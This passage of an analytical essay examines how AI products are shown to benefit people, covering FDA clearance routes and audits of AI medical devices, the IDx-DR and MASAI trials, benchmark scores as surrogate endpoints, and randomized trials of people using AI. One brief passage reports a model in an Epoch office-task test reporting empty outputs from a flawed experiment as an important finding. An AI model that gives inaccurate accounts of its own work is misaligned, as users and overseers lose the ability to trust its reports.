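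FDA's two documents refer to a "Conversation Service" and don't mention a language model. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. But after UpDoc's announcement, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. The two accounts may be compatible, because FDA's 2024 paper reserves that term for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and officials may regard UpDoc's language model as just another way to enter data.

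UpDoc also has a change control plan, which lets the company adjust default settings, add insulin products, expand dosing options, improve the interface and accept data from new sources. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. The plan does not list replacing the language model, so the company would have to assess whether a replacement needed a new application.

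The record does not define the benefit. FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator in which patients enter data by keypad. The company tested the software and its security, and had patients and clinicians try it to check that they could use it safely. It did no clinical testing, so the record does not show whether patients' blood sugar improved.

An investigator could fill that gap with an ordinary trial. The claim might be that the cleared version of UpDoc, used by adults with type 2 diabetes to follow a clinician's insulin plan, lowers average blood sugar over six months by a stated amount compared with the clinic's usual phone calls. A good result would support using UpDoc, but not asking the same language model for insulin advice in a general chatbot, where no clinician has set a plan and no fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

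## What AI medical devices had to show before clearance

UpDoc's maker did not have to show that the app lowers blood sugar. Medicine is the only field in which a US regulator reviews AI products for effectiveness before companies may sell them. Nearly all of these products have a stated use, so their benefit should be much easier to prove than a chatbot's. Yet makers of AI medical devices have rarely had to prove it, mainly because of the route by which their devices reach the market.

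### Three routes to market

Most companies use a route called 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company names a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the two devices work differently, the company must also show that the new one is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If FDA agrees, it finds the devices substantially equivalent and clears the new one, which can then serve as a predicate itself. FDA can ask for test results, but the law does not require a clinical trial of every device.

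A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request, which asks FDA to create a category for it. The company has to justify the device on its own evidence. When FDA grants the request, it also sets "special controls", such as required tests, for every later device in the category. Those later devices can go through 510(k).

High-risk devices need premarket approval, the route closest to drug law. The company must supply evidence that its device is safe and effective, and showing that it resembles another product is not enough.

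*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 entries on FDA's list of AI devices as of October 15, 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 percent) came through 510(k), 40 (2.5 percent) through De Novo and 21 (1.3 percent) through premarket approval. Journal articles often call all of them "FDA-approved", although FDA uses "approved" only for those that came through premarket approval.

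Alshahrani estimated that the list's 1,614 entries represent 1,195 devices, because an updated version of a device can appear as a new entry. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment, in which AI typically does jobs such as reducing image noise. The list does not identify devices that use language models, although the July 2025 version of FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* raised the possibility of doing so.

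A single De Novo decision can serve as the basis for clearing many later products. In 2018 FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. Companies have since received 85 clearances under the same product code. How much those clearances prove depends on the evidence for the early devices and on how strict the special controls are. Alshahrani notes that many AI devices have chains of predicates that lead back to products without AI.

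Clearance is still more than a formality. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes Harrison.ai's petition to exempt four kinds of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. FDA refused in April 2026. It said that every submission it had cleared under one product code over several years had first been placed on hold, each time partly because of problems with the testing methods or results. Many of the companies behind those submissions had already won authorization for similar software. FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice a faulty device, because on a screening mammogram they often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

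These holds are good evidence that FDA checks how well the software performs. But performance here usually means accuracy, and a company can fix every problem FDA finds without learning whether the software makes patients better off.

### What the audits counted

Three audits of the FDA's list of AI medical devices reported headline figures ranging from 3 devices to 505. The figures are compatible because the researchers counted different things.

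Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched FDA's public summaries of the 1,357 AI devices it had authorized by December 5, 2025 for registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. They found trials for 34 devices (2.5 percent). The main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of the trials, and a process measure such as efficiency in 3. Only 3 had a main endpoint that directly reflected patients' health, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

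The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned each trial before collecting its data, but the detailed breakdown lists 4 as retrospective, which leaves 30. The 3 devices in the title had trials that set out to measure patients' health, but Abulibdeh and colleagues do not report whether those trials found a benefit.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) used a much less demanding criterion in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. They checked whether FDA's public documents reported any clinical performance study, which could be as simple as running the software on stored scans. The documents reported such a study for 505 (56 percent) of the 903 devices on the list by August 2024, stated that there was none for 218, and gave no information either way for 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were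 prospective but not randomized, and 12 were randomized. The documents did not give the design of the other 259.

The earliest of the three audits covered the 691 AI devices that FDA had authorized by July 2023. FDA's summaries gave a study design for 368 of them, mentioned a randomized trial for 6, and reported patient outcomes for 3. The published figure of 1.6 percent for randomized trials is a share of the 368 devices, and the share of all 691 is 0.9 percent. Similarly, Windecker and colleagues' 12 randomized studies are 2.4 percent of the devices with a study but 1.3 percent of all the devices they reviewed.

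| Devices authorized by | Number | What the researchers looked for | Prospective | Randomized | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 691 | Study details in FDA summaries | 53 | 6 | 3 |
| August 2024 (Windecker and colleagues) | 903 | Any clinical performance study | 53 | 12 | Not counted |
| December 2025 (Abulibdeh and colleagues) | 1,357 | Registered trials | 30 | Not counted | 3 |

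All these counts are probably too low, since they depend on what companies and FDA chose to put in public documents. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reports prospective testing for 33 of 717 radiology devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only 3 of 1,059, so searching for registration numbers evidently misses most prospective tests. It would also miss a trial that a university ran after a device was on sale. But the undercount would have to be enormous to change the general picture, because none of the three audits found randomized evidence for as many as 2 percent of devices or patient outcomes for as many as 1 percent.

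### An eye test judged on accuracy

Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness. Regular screening prevents about 95 percent of the vision loss, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but many patients are never screened. In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, the first AI system authorized to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

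Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 people with diabetes in primary care offices. Abràmoff had founded the company that makes it. The researchers compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre, which worked from wider photographs and additional scans. They had fixed targets in advance for two measures of accuracy:

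- **Sensitivity**, the share of people with the disease whom the system catches, was 87.2 percent, against a target of 85 percent.
- **Specificity**, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly passes, was 90.7 percent, against a target of 82.5 percent.

The system could also read the photographs of 96.1 percent of patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true sensitivity may be slightly below the target.

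*A Rapid Review of Interventions to Improve Care* describes the result as superiority to the standard approach. This is misleading because the trial had no comparison group examined by eye doctors in the usual way. The system exceeded numerical targets, which does not show that it did better than a doctor.

Suppose a clinic uses the system on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. At the trial's rates, it would catch about 174 of the 200 and miss about 26. It would also refer about 74 people without the disease, so roughly 70 percent of the referrals would be correct. The clinic could use these numbers to plan how many specialist appointments it needs, but not to predict how many patients will keep their sight, because that also depends on who attends the appointment and what treatment they get.

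The De Novo decision also set a standard for competitors. FDA's special controls for this kind of software require clinical performance data, and a rival system, EyeArt, had its own pivotal trial before FDA cleared it in 2020. A 510(k) clearance can therefore involve substantial clinical testing if FDA required it of the first device in the category.

### A screening programme with and without AI

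The MASAI trial tested the use of AI in breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it, as Lund University explains. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

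In the early screening results, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do in the AI group and found 29 percent more cancers without raising more false alarms (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*). But finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause trouble.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main endpoint, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard group (1.76 per 1,000), which is 12 percent fewer with AI. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent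 more.

The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would count as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher. The result narrowly meets that test. The trial supports the conclusion that a programme can cut its reading workload substantially without letting many more cancers through, which is a real benefit for a health system short of radiologists. It does not show that AI prevents interval cancers, so Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* overstates the result in saying that AI "reduces" them by 12 percent.

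MASAI also shows how accuracy can improve by more than the outcome does. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
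| With AI | 338 | 82 | 338 / 420 = 80.5% |
| Standard reading | 262 | 93 | 262 / 355 = 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 percent, so most of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those would probably have been diagnosed after the two years, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have harmed anyone. A sensitivity figure can't separate the two kinds, though longer follow-up could help.

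MASAI's main result appeared nearly five years after the first women joined, and the trial needed more than 100,000 participants to produce 175 interval cancers. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies run outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. That could be enough for a common outcome such as hospital readmission, but at MASAI's rates, a trial of 2,000 women would produce about three interval cancers, far too few for a comparison.

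### Whether few trials means little benefit

The audits do not show that the other 1,354 devices are useless. Showing that would take a large trial that failed to find a benefit, and most devices have no public trial of patient outcomes.

Makers of AI medical devices have little reason to run outcome trials, even when their devices work. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors reward clearance, that insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves outcomes, and that the software may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. These pressures apply to good and bad devices alike, so the lack of an outcome trial is very weak evidence that a device doesn't work.

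Assuming a benefit would be just as wrong, because so many promising drugs fail in phase 3. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis warning model that more than half of US hospitals had adopted. When outside researchers tested it, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. The case shows that hospitals will widely adopt a tool before anyone has independently checked it, though it is not a failure of clearance, since the FDA had not cleared the model.

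A better defence of accuracy testing is that many AI devices only measure something. The maker of a thermometer only has to show that it reads correctly, not that it saves lives, because doctors already know what to do about a fever.

This works if the new tool detects the same condition as the old test, if treating that condition is known to help, and if people act on the new result as they did on the old one. The retinopathy system comes close to meeting these conditions. It looks for a disease that specialists have long graded from photographs, and early treatment is known to save sight. The main doubt is whether the patients it refers will go to the specialist. AI that removes noise from scans may also meet the conditions, as long as it does not remove signs of disease.

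Mammography AI fits less well because it changes which cancers doctors find, and the trials that established the value of breast screening do not show whether treating the additional cancers helps.

For software that measures fatty deposits in the arteries of the heart, even the claim to measure correctly needs more proof than clearance provides. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* notes that clearance certifies a device's equivalence to a predicate but not its agreement with other devices now on sale, and that the evidence on agreement is less favourable. If two cleared programs give different readings for the same patient, doctors cannot safely apply a treatment threshold from a study of one program to readings from the other.

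How people respond to a tool is also hard to predict from its accuracy. A radiologist may overrule a correct warning or accept a false one. The review of FDA's documents found that only 56 of the 717 radiology devices had been tested with a person using them. For the rest, the public record contains little evidence of how much they would improve a doctor's decisions.

A device's accuracy can also understate its benefit. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the ACCESS trial, in which all of the young people with diabetes who were offered an eye exam by autonomous AI completed it, compared with 22 percent of those referred to a specialist in the usual way. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy and a specialist would catch 95 percent of cases. If only 22 see the specialist, about 21 get a diagnosis. A less accurate system that tests all 100 and catches 87 percent finds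 87 cases. Even if only half of those 87 patients follow up, about twice as many reach treatment as with specialist referral.

### What "cleared" tells a buyer

To get a device cleared, its maker must commit to an intended use and convince FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA has described the devices on its AI list as having passed "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness" (AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*). A hospital can't tell from clearance alone whether that review included a large prospective study or no clinical study at all.

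The buyer can identify the type of authorization from the start of the submission number, which is K for a 510(k) clearance, DEN for a De Novo grant and P for a premarket approval. FDA's summary may describe the tests. Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers behind the audit of 1,357 devices, advises buyers to ask for the trial's registration number and main endpoint, and to ask whether its participants resembled their own patients and whom it excluded (AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). The last question matters because 42 percent of the registered cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, who may still need the device in an emergency.

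The legal test for clearance is equivalence to a predicate, which may be old and may not be the product the hospital would otherwise use. A cleared device is therefore not necessarily better than what the hospital already has. To know whether to replace its present system, the hospital needs a study that compares the two.

Substantial equivalence would be an attractive model for regulating general-purpose AI because it suits products that are updated often. A developer could test a new chatbot against last year's and submit the comparison within weeks. But as with a drug shown only to be no worse than an older one, the comparison would prove benefit only if the older product's benefit had already been proven. Someone would first have to run a trial like IDx-DR's for each use the developer wanted to claim.

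## Benchmark scores as surrogate endpoints

A developer that had to prove something about a model before release would probably start with benchmark scores, which it can produce in days, whereas the MASAI trial took years. Like tumour size in a cancer trial, a benchmark score could serve only as a surrogate endpoint. To justify relying on it, the developer would need evidence that people do better when they use models with higher scores.

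### How medicine tests a surrogate

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra heartbeats. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent).

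The extra beats were a warning sign, and the drugs reduced them. But the drugs could also set off fatal heart rhythms, which doctors could not predict by counting extra beats. So even when a surrogate correlates strongly with an outcome, a product that improves the surrogate may not improve the outcome.

In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for a surrogate that would rule out this kind of mistake. In simplified form, they are:

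1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The CAST drugs failed the fourth condition because they affected survival in a way that did not involve the extra heartbeats. For AI models, the condition would require that two models with the same score help their users equally, even if one explains its answers clearly and the other fills them with jargon.

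The fourth condition is very hard to prove, since a small trial can easily miss a leftover effect. Statisticians therefore often look at the association across many trials. Each trial supplies one point, which records how much the treatment improved the surrogate and how much it improved the outcome. They then fit a line through the points:

**effect on outcome = a + b × gain in surrogate + error**

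The slope b is the extra benefit that comes with each extra point on the surrogate. The constant a is the expected effect of a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged, and the error is how far a particular trial falls from the line.

In an invented example, researchers run many trials in which some support staff get a new model and others keep the old one. The gain is the difference between the two models' benchmark scores, and the effect is the difference in complaints resolved per 100. The fitted line has a = −2 and b = 0.5, and the researchers expect 95 percent of new trials to fall within 6 complaints of the line. The negative a would mean that staff who switch to a model with the same score resolve about 2 fewer complaints per 100 on average, perhaps because they have to get used to the new model.

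| Gain in score | Predicted effect per 100 complaints | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0 | −6 to +6 |
| 10 points | +3 | −3 to +9 |
| 16 points | +6 | 0 to +12 |
| 20 points | +8 | +2 to +14 |

Only a gain above 16 points puts the whole range above zero, because −2 + 0.5 × 16 − 6 = 0. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. A 10-point gain would be more likely to help than to harm, but a regulator could not rule out harm. If the regulator wanted a reduction of at least 5 complaints per 100, the gain would have to exceed 26 points.

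The threshold depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of ±2, a gain above 8 points would be enough. Running more trials would estimate the line more precisely, but it would not remove the real differences between models with the same score. If the old model scores 90 percent, the new one can gain at most 10 points, so this benchmark could never predict a benefit, however good the new model was.

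### The trials this would take

To fit such a line for AI, researchers would need randomized trials that study the same use and measure the same outcome, each comparing two models with known scores on the same benchmark. Covering one use with twenty trials of 700 people each would take 14,000 participants. The trials should include some models whose developers trained specifically for the benchmark, because a failure like CAST's is most likely with those models.

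Many existing trials of people working with AI would not help validate a benchmark, because they compare people who use a model with people who don't. The alternative to the model, such as a search engine or a colleague, has no benchmark score, so there is no gain in score to plot on the horizontal axis. Like substantial equivalence, a validated benchmark could therefore compare a new model only with an older one.

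Nobody appears to have published a set of trials like this for any benchmark. The closest study is Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an experiment that randomly assigned professional translators to use one of 13 models or none. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators finished about 12 percent faster. The design is right, but the surrogate was computing power rather than benchmark scores, and the experiment covered only one occupation.

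Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. The group's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions the hope that a point on this index might one day translate into an amount of revenue. Even that would not validate the index, because people also pay for products that don't work, as they did for Banbar, the sham diabetes remedy.

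### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

At a minimum, a benchmark should measure the ability in its title. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a personality trait directly and have to infer it from answers to questions. Researchers have to infer "reasoning" in a language model in much the same way.

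In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark makers deal with it. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and narrowed these to 522 using keywords and then a language model. From those, 29 experts picked the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, the experts recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and what its makers concluded.

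About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most of them a reader can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. About 53 percent gave some evidence of construct validity, and 31 percent compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is the closest of these practices to checking a surrogate endpoint.

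The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The percentages are rough, because two experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, but there are more recent signs of the same trouble. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch had newly reviewed eight benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed. It had too little information to judge the other four. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a flaw in coding benchmarks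 built from open-source projects. The automated tests were written to check one particular fix, so they can reject a different fix that also works.

If language models that do well on one reasoning benchmark also do well on others, a common ability may explain the pattern. Psychologists have long used factor models to estimate such abilities. But larger language models do better on almost everything, so the "ability" that a standard factor model extracts from benchmark scores is often a stand-in for size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) built a statistical model in which size influences several underlying abilities, and those abilities produce the scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method based on scaling laws, which relate a model's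 performance to its size.

This validates scores against other scores, with no users involved. The finding about size complicates any attempt to validate scores against benefit to users. If larger models both score higher on a benchmark and help people more, scores will correlate with benefit across models even if the benchmark's content is irrelevant to what users need. A developer that trained on similar questions would then raise the score without helping users more, much as the CAST drugs removed the extra heartbeats without removing the danger.

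A benchmark can have good construct validity and still be a poor surrogate, because users may not benefit from the ability it measures. It is also possible for a benchmark with poor construct validity to be a good surrogate. For example, a set of logic puzzles might predict how well a model helps with office work, as long as both depend on the same general ability and nobody trains models for the puzzles.

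### A good score that did not reach the user

Medical exam questions are a popular benchmark, and Andrew Bean also led a randomized study of whether a model's medical knowledge helps the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and other researchers, mostly at Oxford, gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to decide what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

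When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better on either measure than the people who used their normal sources.

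Some participants left out important symptoms. Others did not mention in their answer a relevant condition that the model had suggested. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with patients simulated by a language model. This would have been a cheap way to catch the problem before release, but the simulations did not predict how real people would fail.

All three models date from 2024, and the participants were imagining an illness. A newer chatbot may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current products. The study does show that a model can score nearly 95 percent on a task and give its users no measurable advantage on that task. If there were a way to score the control group's search engines, the study would be a point far to the right in the regression, with an effect of zero or less.

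### Code that passes the tests

Coding benchmarks have an advantage over medical exams because many of their tasks come from real work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people reported in open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests determine whether it passes. In a real project, a maintainer would decide whether to accept the fix.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the two judgments. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by five models, the newest from September 2025, and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes. To correct for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's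 acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent.

After this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 points below their benchmark scores, or 35 points without the correction. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem.

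A benchmark can be a good surrogate despite a 24-point gap if acceptance rises predictably with the score. If every model's acceptance rate were exactly 24 points below its score, a 10-point gain in score would still mean a 10-point gain in acceptance. METR's evidence on this relationship is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores did, with a standard error of 5.5, so the two may have risen equally fast. When METR counted only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than scores.

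The study has better evidence against Prentice's fourth condition. The maintainers reviewed 61 test-passing fixes from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the two models did about equally well on the tests. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models, and a company choosing between the two models by score alone would have missed that.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. Acceptance is also still a surrogate, because an accepted fix saves no time if a maintainer spends longer checking it than it would take to write one. This may help explain why an early trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

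### Tasks from an actual office

Epoch AI tried to get closer to real work by testing models on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning research and drafting a short article. Reviewers marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

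Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty answers as an important finding about those models. A user who knew the subject might catch the mistake and still save time, but others could end up worse off than without the model.

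The results also suggest that benefit may not rise linearly with quality. A model that improves from meeting 40 percent of the criteria to meeting 65 percent may save an employer little if someone still has to check and repair everything. The last few percentage points can matter much more. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

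In November Epoch tested a new set of six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but on the office tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. If the index captured everything that mattered for this work, the two models should have done about equally well.

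With about 11 tasks, the 17-point difference in the average could come from just two tasks on which one model did very well and the other failed. In the October round, the two leaders were close on the index and tied on the office tasks, as a good surrogate would predict. All the tasks came from one employer that studies AI. The November result shows that models with equal index scores can differ a lot on a particular set of tasks. A buyer with different tasks should take that seriously, but the result does not show that Fable 5.2 would do better in another office.

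The models in October were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a computer or an answer key can check the result, and on open-ended ones. Most benchmarks use verifiable tasks because they are easy to score. If the chasm is growing, a line fitted to today's models would overestimate how well future models perform in open-ended uses.

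However, Epoch's two rounds give some reason to think that performance on open-ended work is improving. The best average rose from 65 percent in October to 82 percent in November, a large gain for one month if the tasks and marking were comparable.

Some benchmark makers have responded by taking their tasks from paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses entire projects from online freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture and game development, and human graders compare a model's work with a professional's. Other makers ask professionals to write new tasks. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?*, the makers of one such benchmark, which covers banking, consulting and law, also used language models to make the tasks harder. Harder tasks separate the best models more clearly, but they may be less like the work most people in those jobs do. Even a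 perfect copy of a freelance project would not show what happens when a person works with the model, which is where the medical study found the loss.

### What high scores across many benchmarks support

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that scores on very different tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI's index depends on this correlation, and Epoch offers two possible explanations for it. Developers may work on every field at once, for example by buying training data for each. Or there may be a general capability behind all the scores, somewhat like IQ in people. If the second explanation is right, a higher index score should mean better results on tasks that no benchmark covers, including many that users want done.

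Two results make it less plausible that benchmark scores rise only because developers train models for the tests. Models have improved at puzzles drawn from a game that Epoch has not disclosed, so developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also do almost as well on a large programming benchmark in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results still come from tests, though, and Epoch says it does not know how far such improvements extend to tasks that are hard to check.

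Large gains have also come with new uses. Epoch links ChatGPT's popularity to AI becoming able to hold a reasonable conversation about almost any subject, and the popularity of Claude Code, a programming tool, to AI becoming able to make a decent attempt at almost any coding task. These uses have probably helped some people. But observers picked out these moments afterwards, and there is no matching list of large gains that led to nothing, so the examples can't be used to estimate how much outcomes improve for a given gain in benchmark scores.

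The defence is strongest when two models' scores are far apart. If a new model greatly outscores an old one on many independent benchmarks, it can very probably do more, and some users will probably benefit. In the invented example, a gain of 40 points would be well above the threshold even if the margin were twice as wide. Nobody could tell from the scores which users would benefit or by how much. A large gain on only one benchmark would be much weaker evidence, because the developer could have trained the model for that benchmark.

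A regulator deciding on a release would usually face a much smaller difference. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in Epoch's October newsletter, so Epoch's estimates for a single model can differ by as much as the gap between two leading models. The order also depends on the use. Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. A company buying a coding assistant would have done better to use the software engineering scores instead of the overall index, then try both models on its own code.

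The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is unproven but "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, and it can require the company to confirm the benefit in later trials. A large gain across many benchmarks might meet a similar standard for a specific use where testers have compared scores with the judgment of people who do the work, such as fixing software bugs. For medical advice to the public, the Oxford study is a reason to require a trial with users first.

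## Randomized trials of people working with AI

Randomized trials like the Oxford study of medical advice test an efficacy claim directly, without relying on a benchmark score. Researchers have run them on programmers, students and clinicians. The results depend heavily on the endpoint and comparator.

### Software

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI makes skilled programmers faster. The 16 developers in the study had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models between February and June 2025.

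The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. A regulator who relied on the developers' own reports would have approved a tool that slowed them down.

Becker and colleagues had the developers define each task before random assignment. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). AI can raise those counts without getting more done, by writing wordier code or splitting the same work into more pieces.

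METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that the ten returning developers were 18 percent faster with AI and the 47 new ones were 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

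A trial can miss a large benefit from AI if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, AI appears to save nothing. The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

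The 19 percent slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but it could not estimate how much more.

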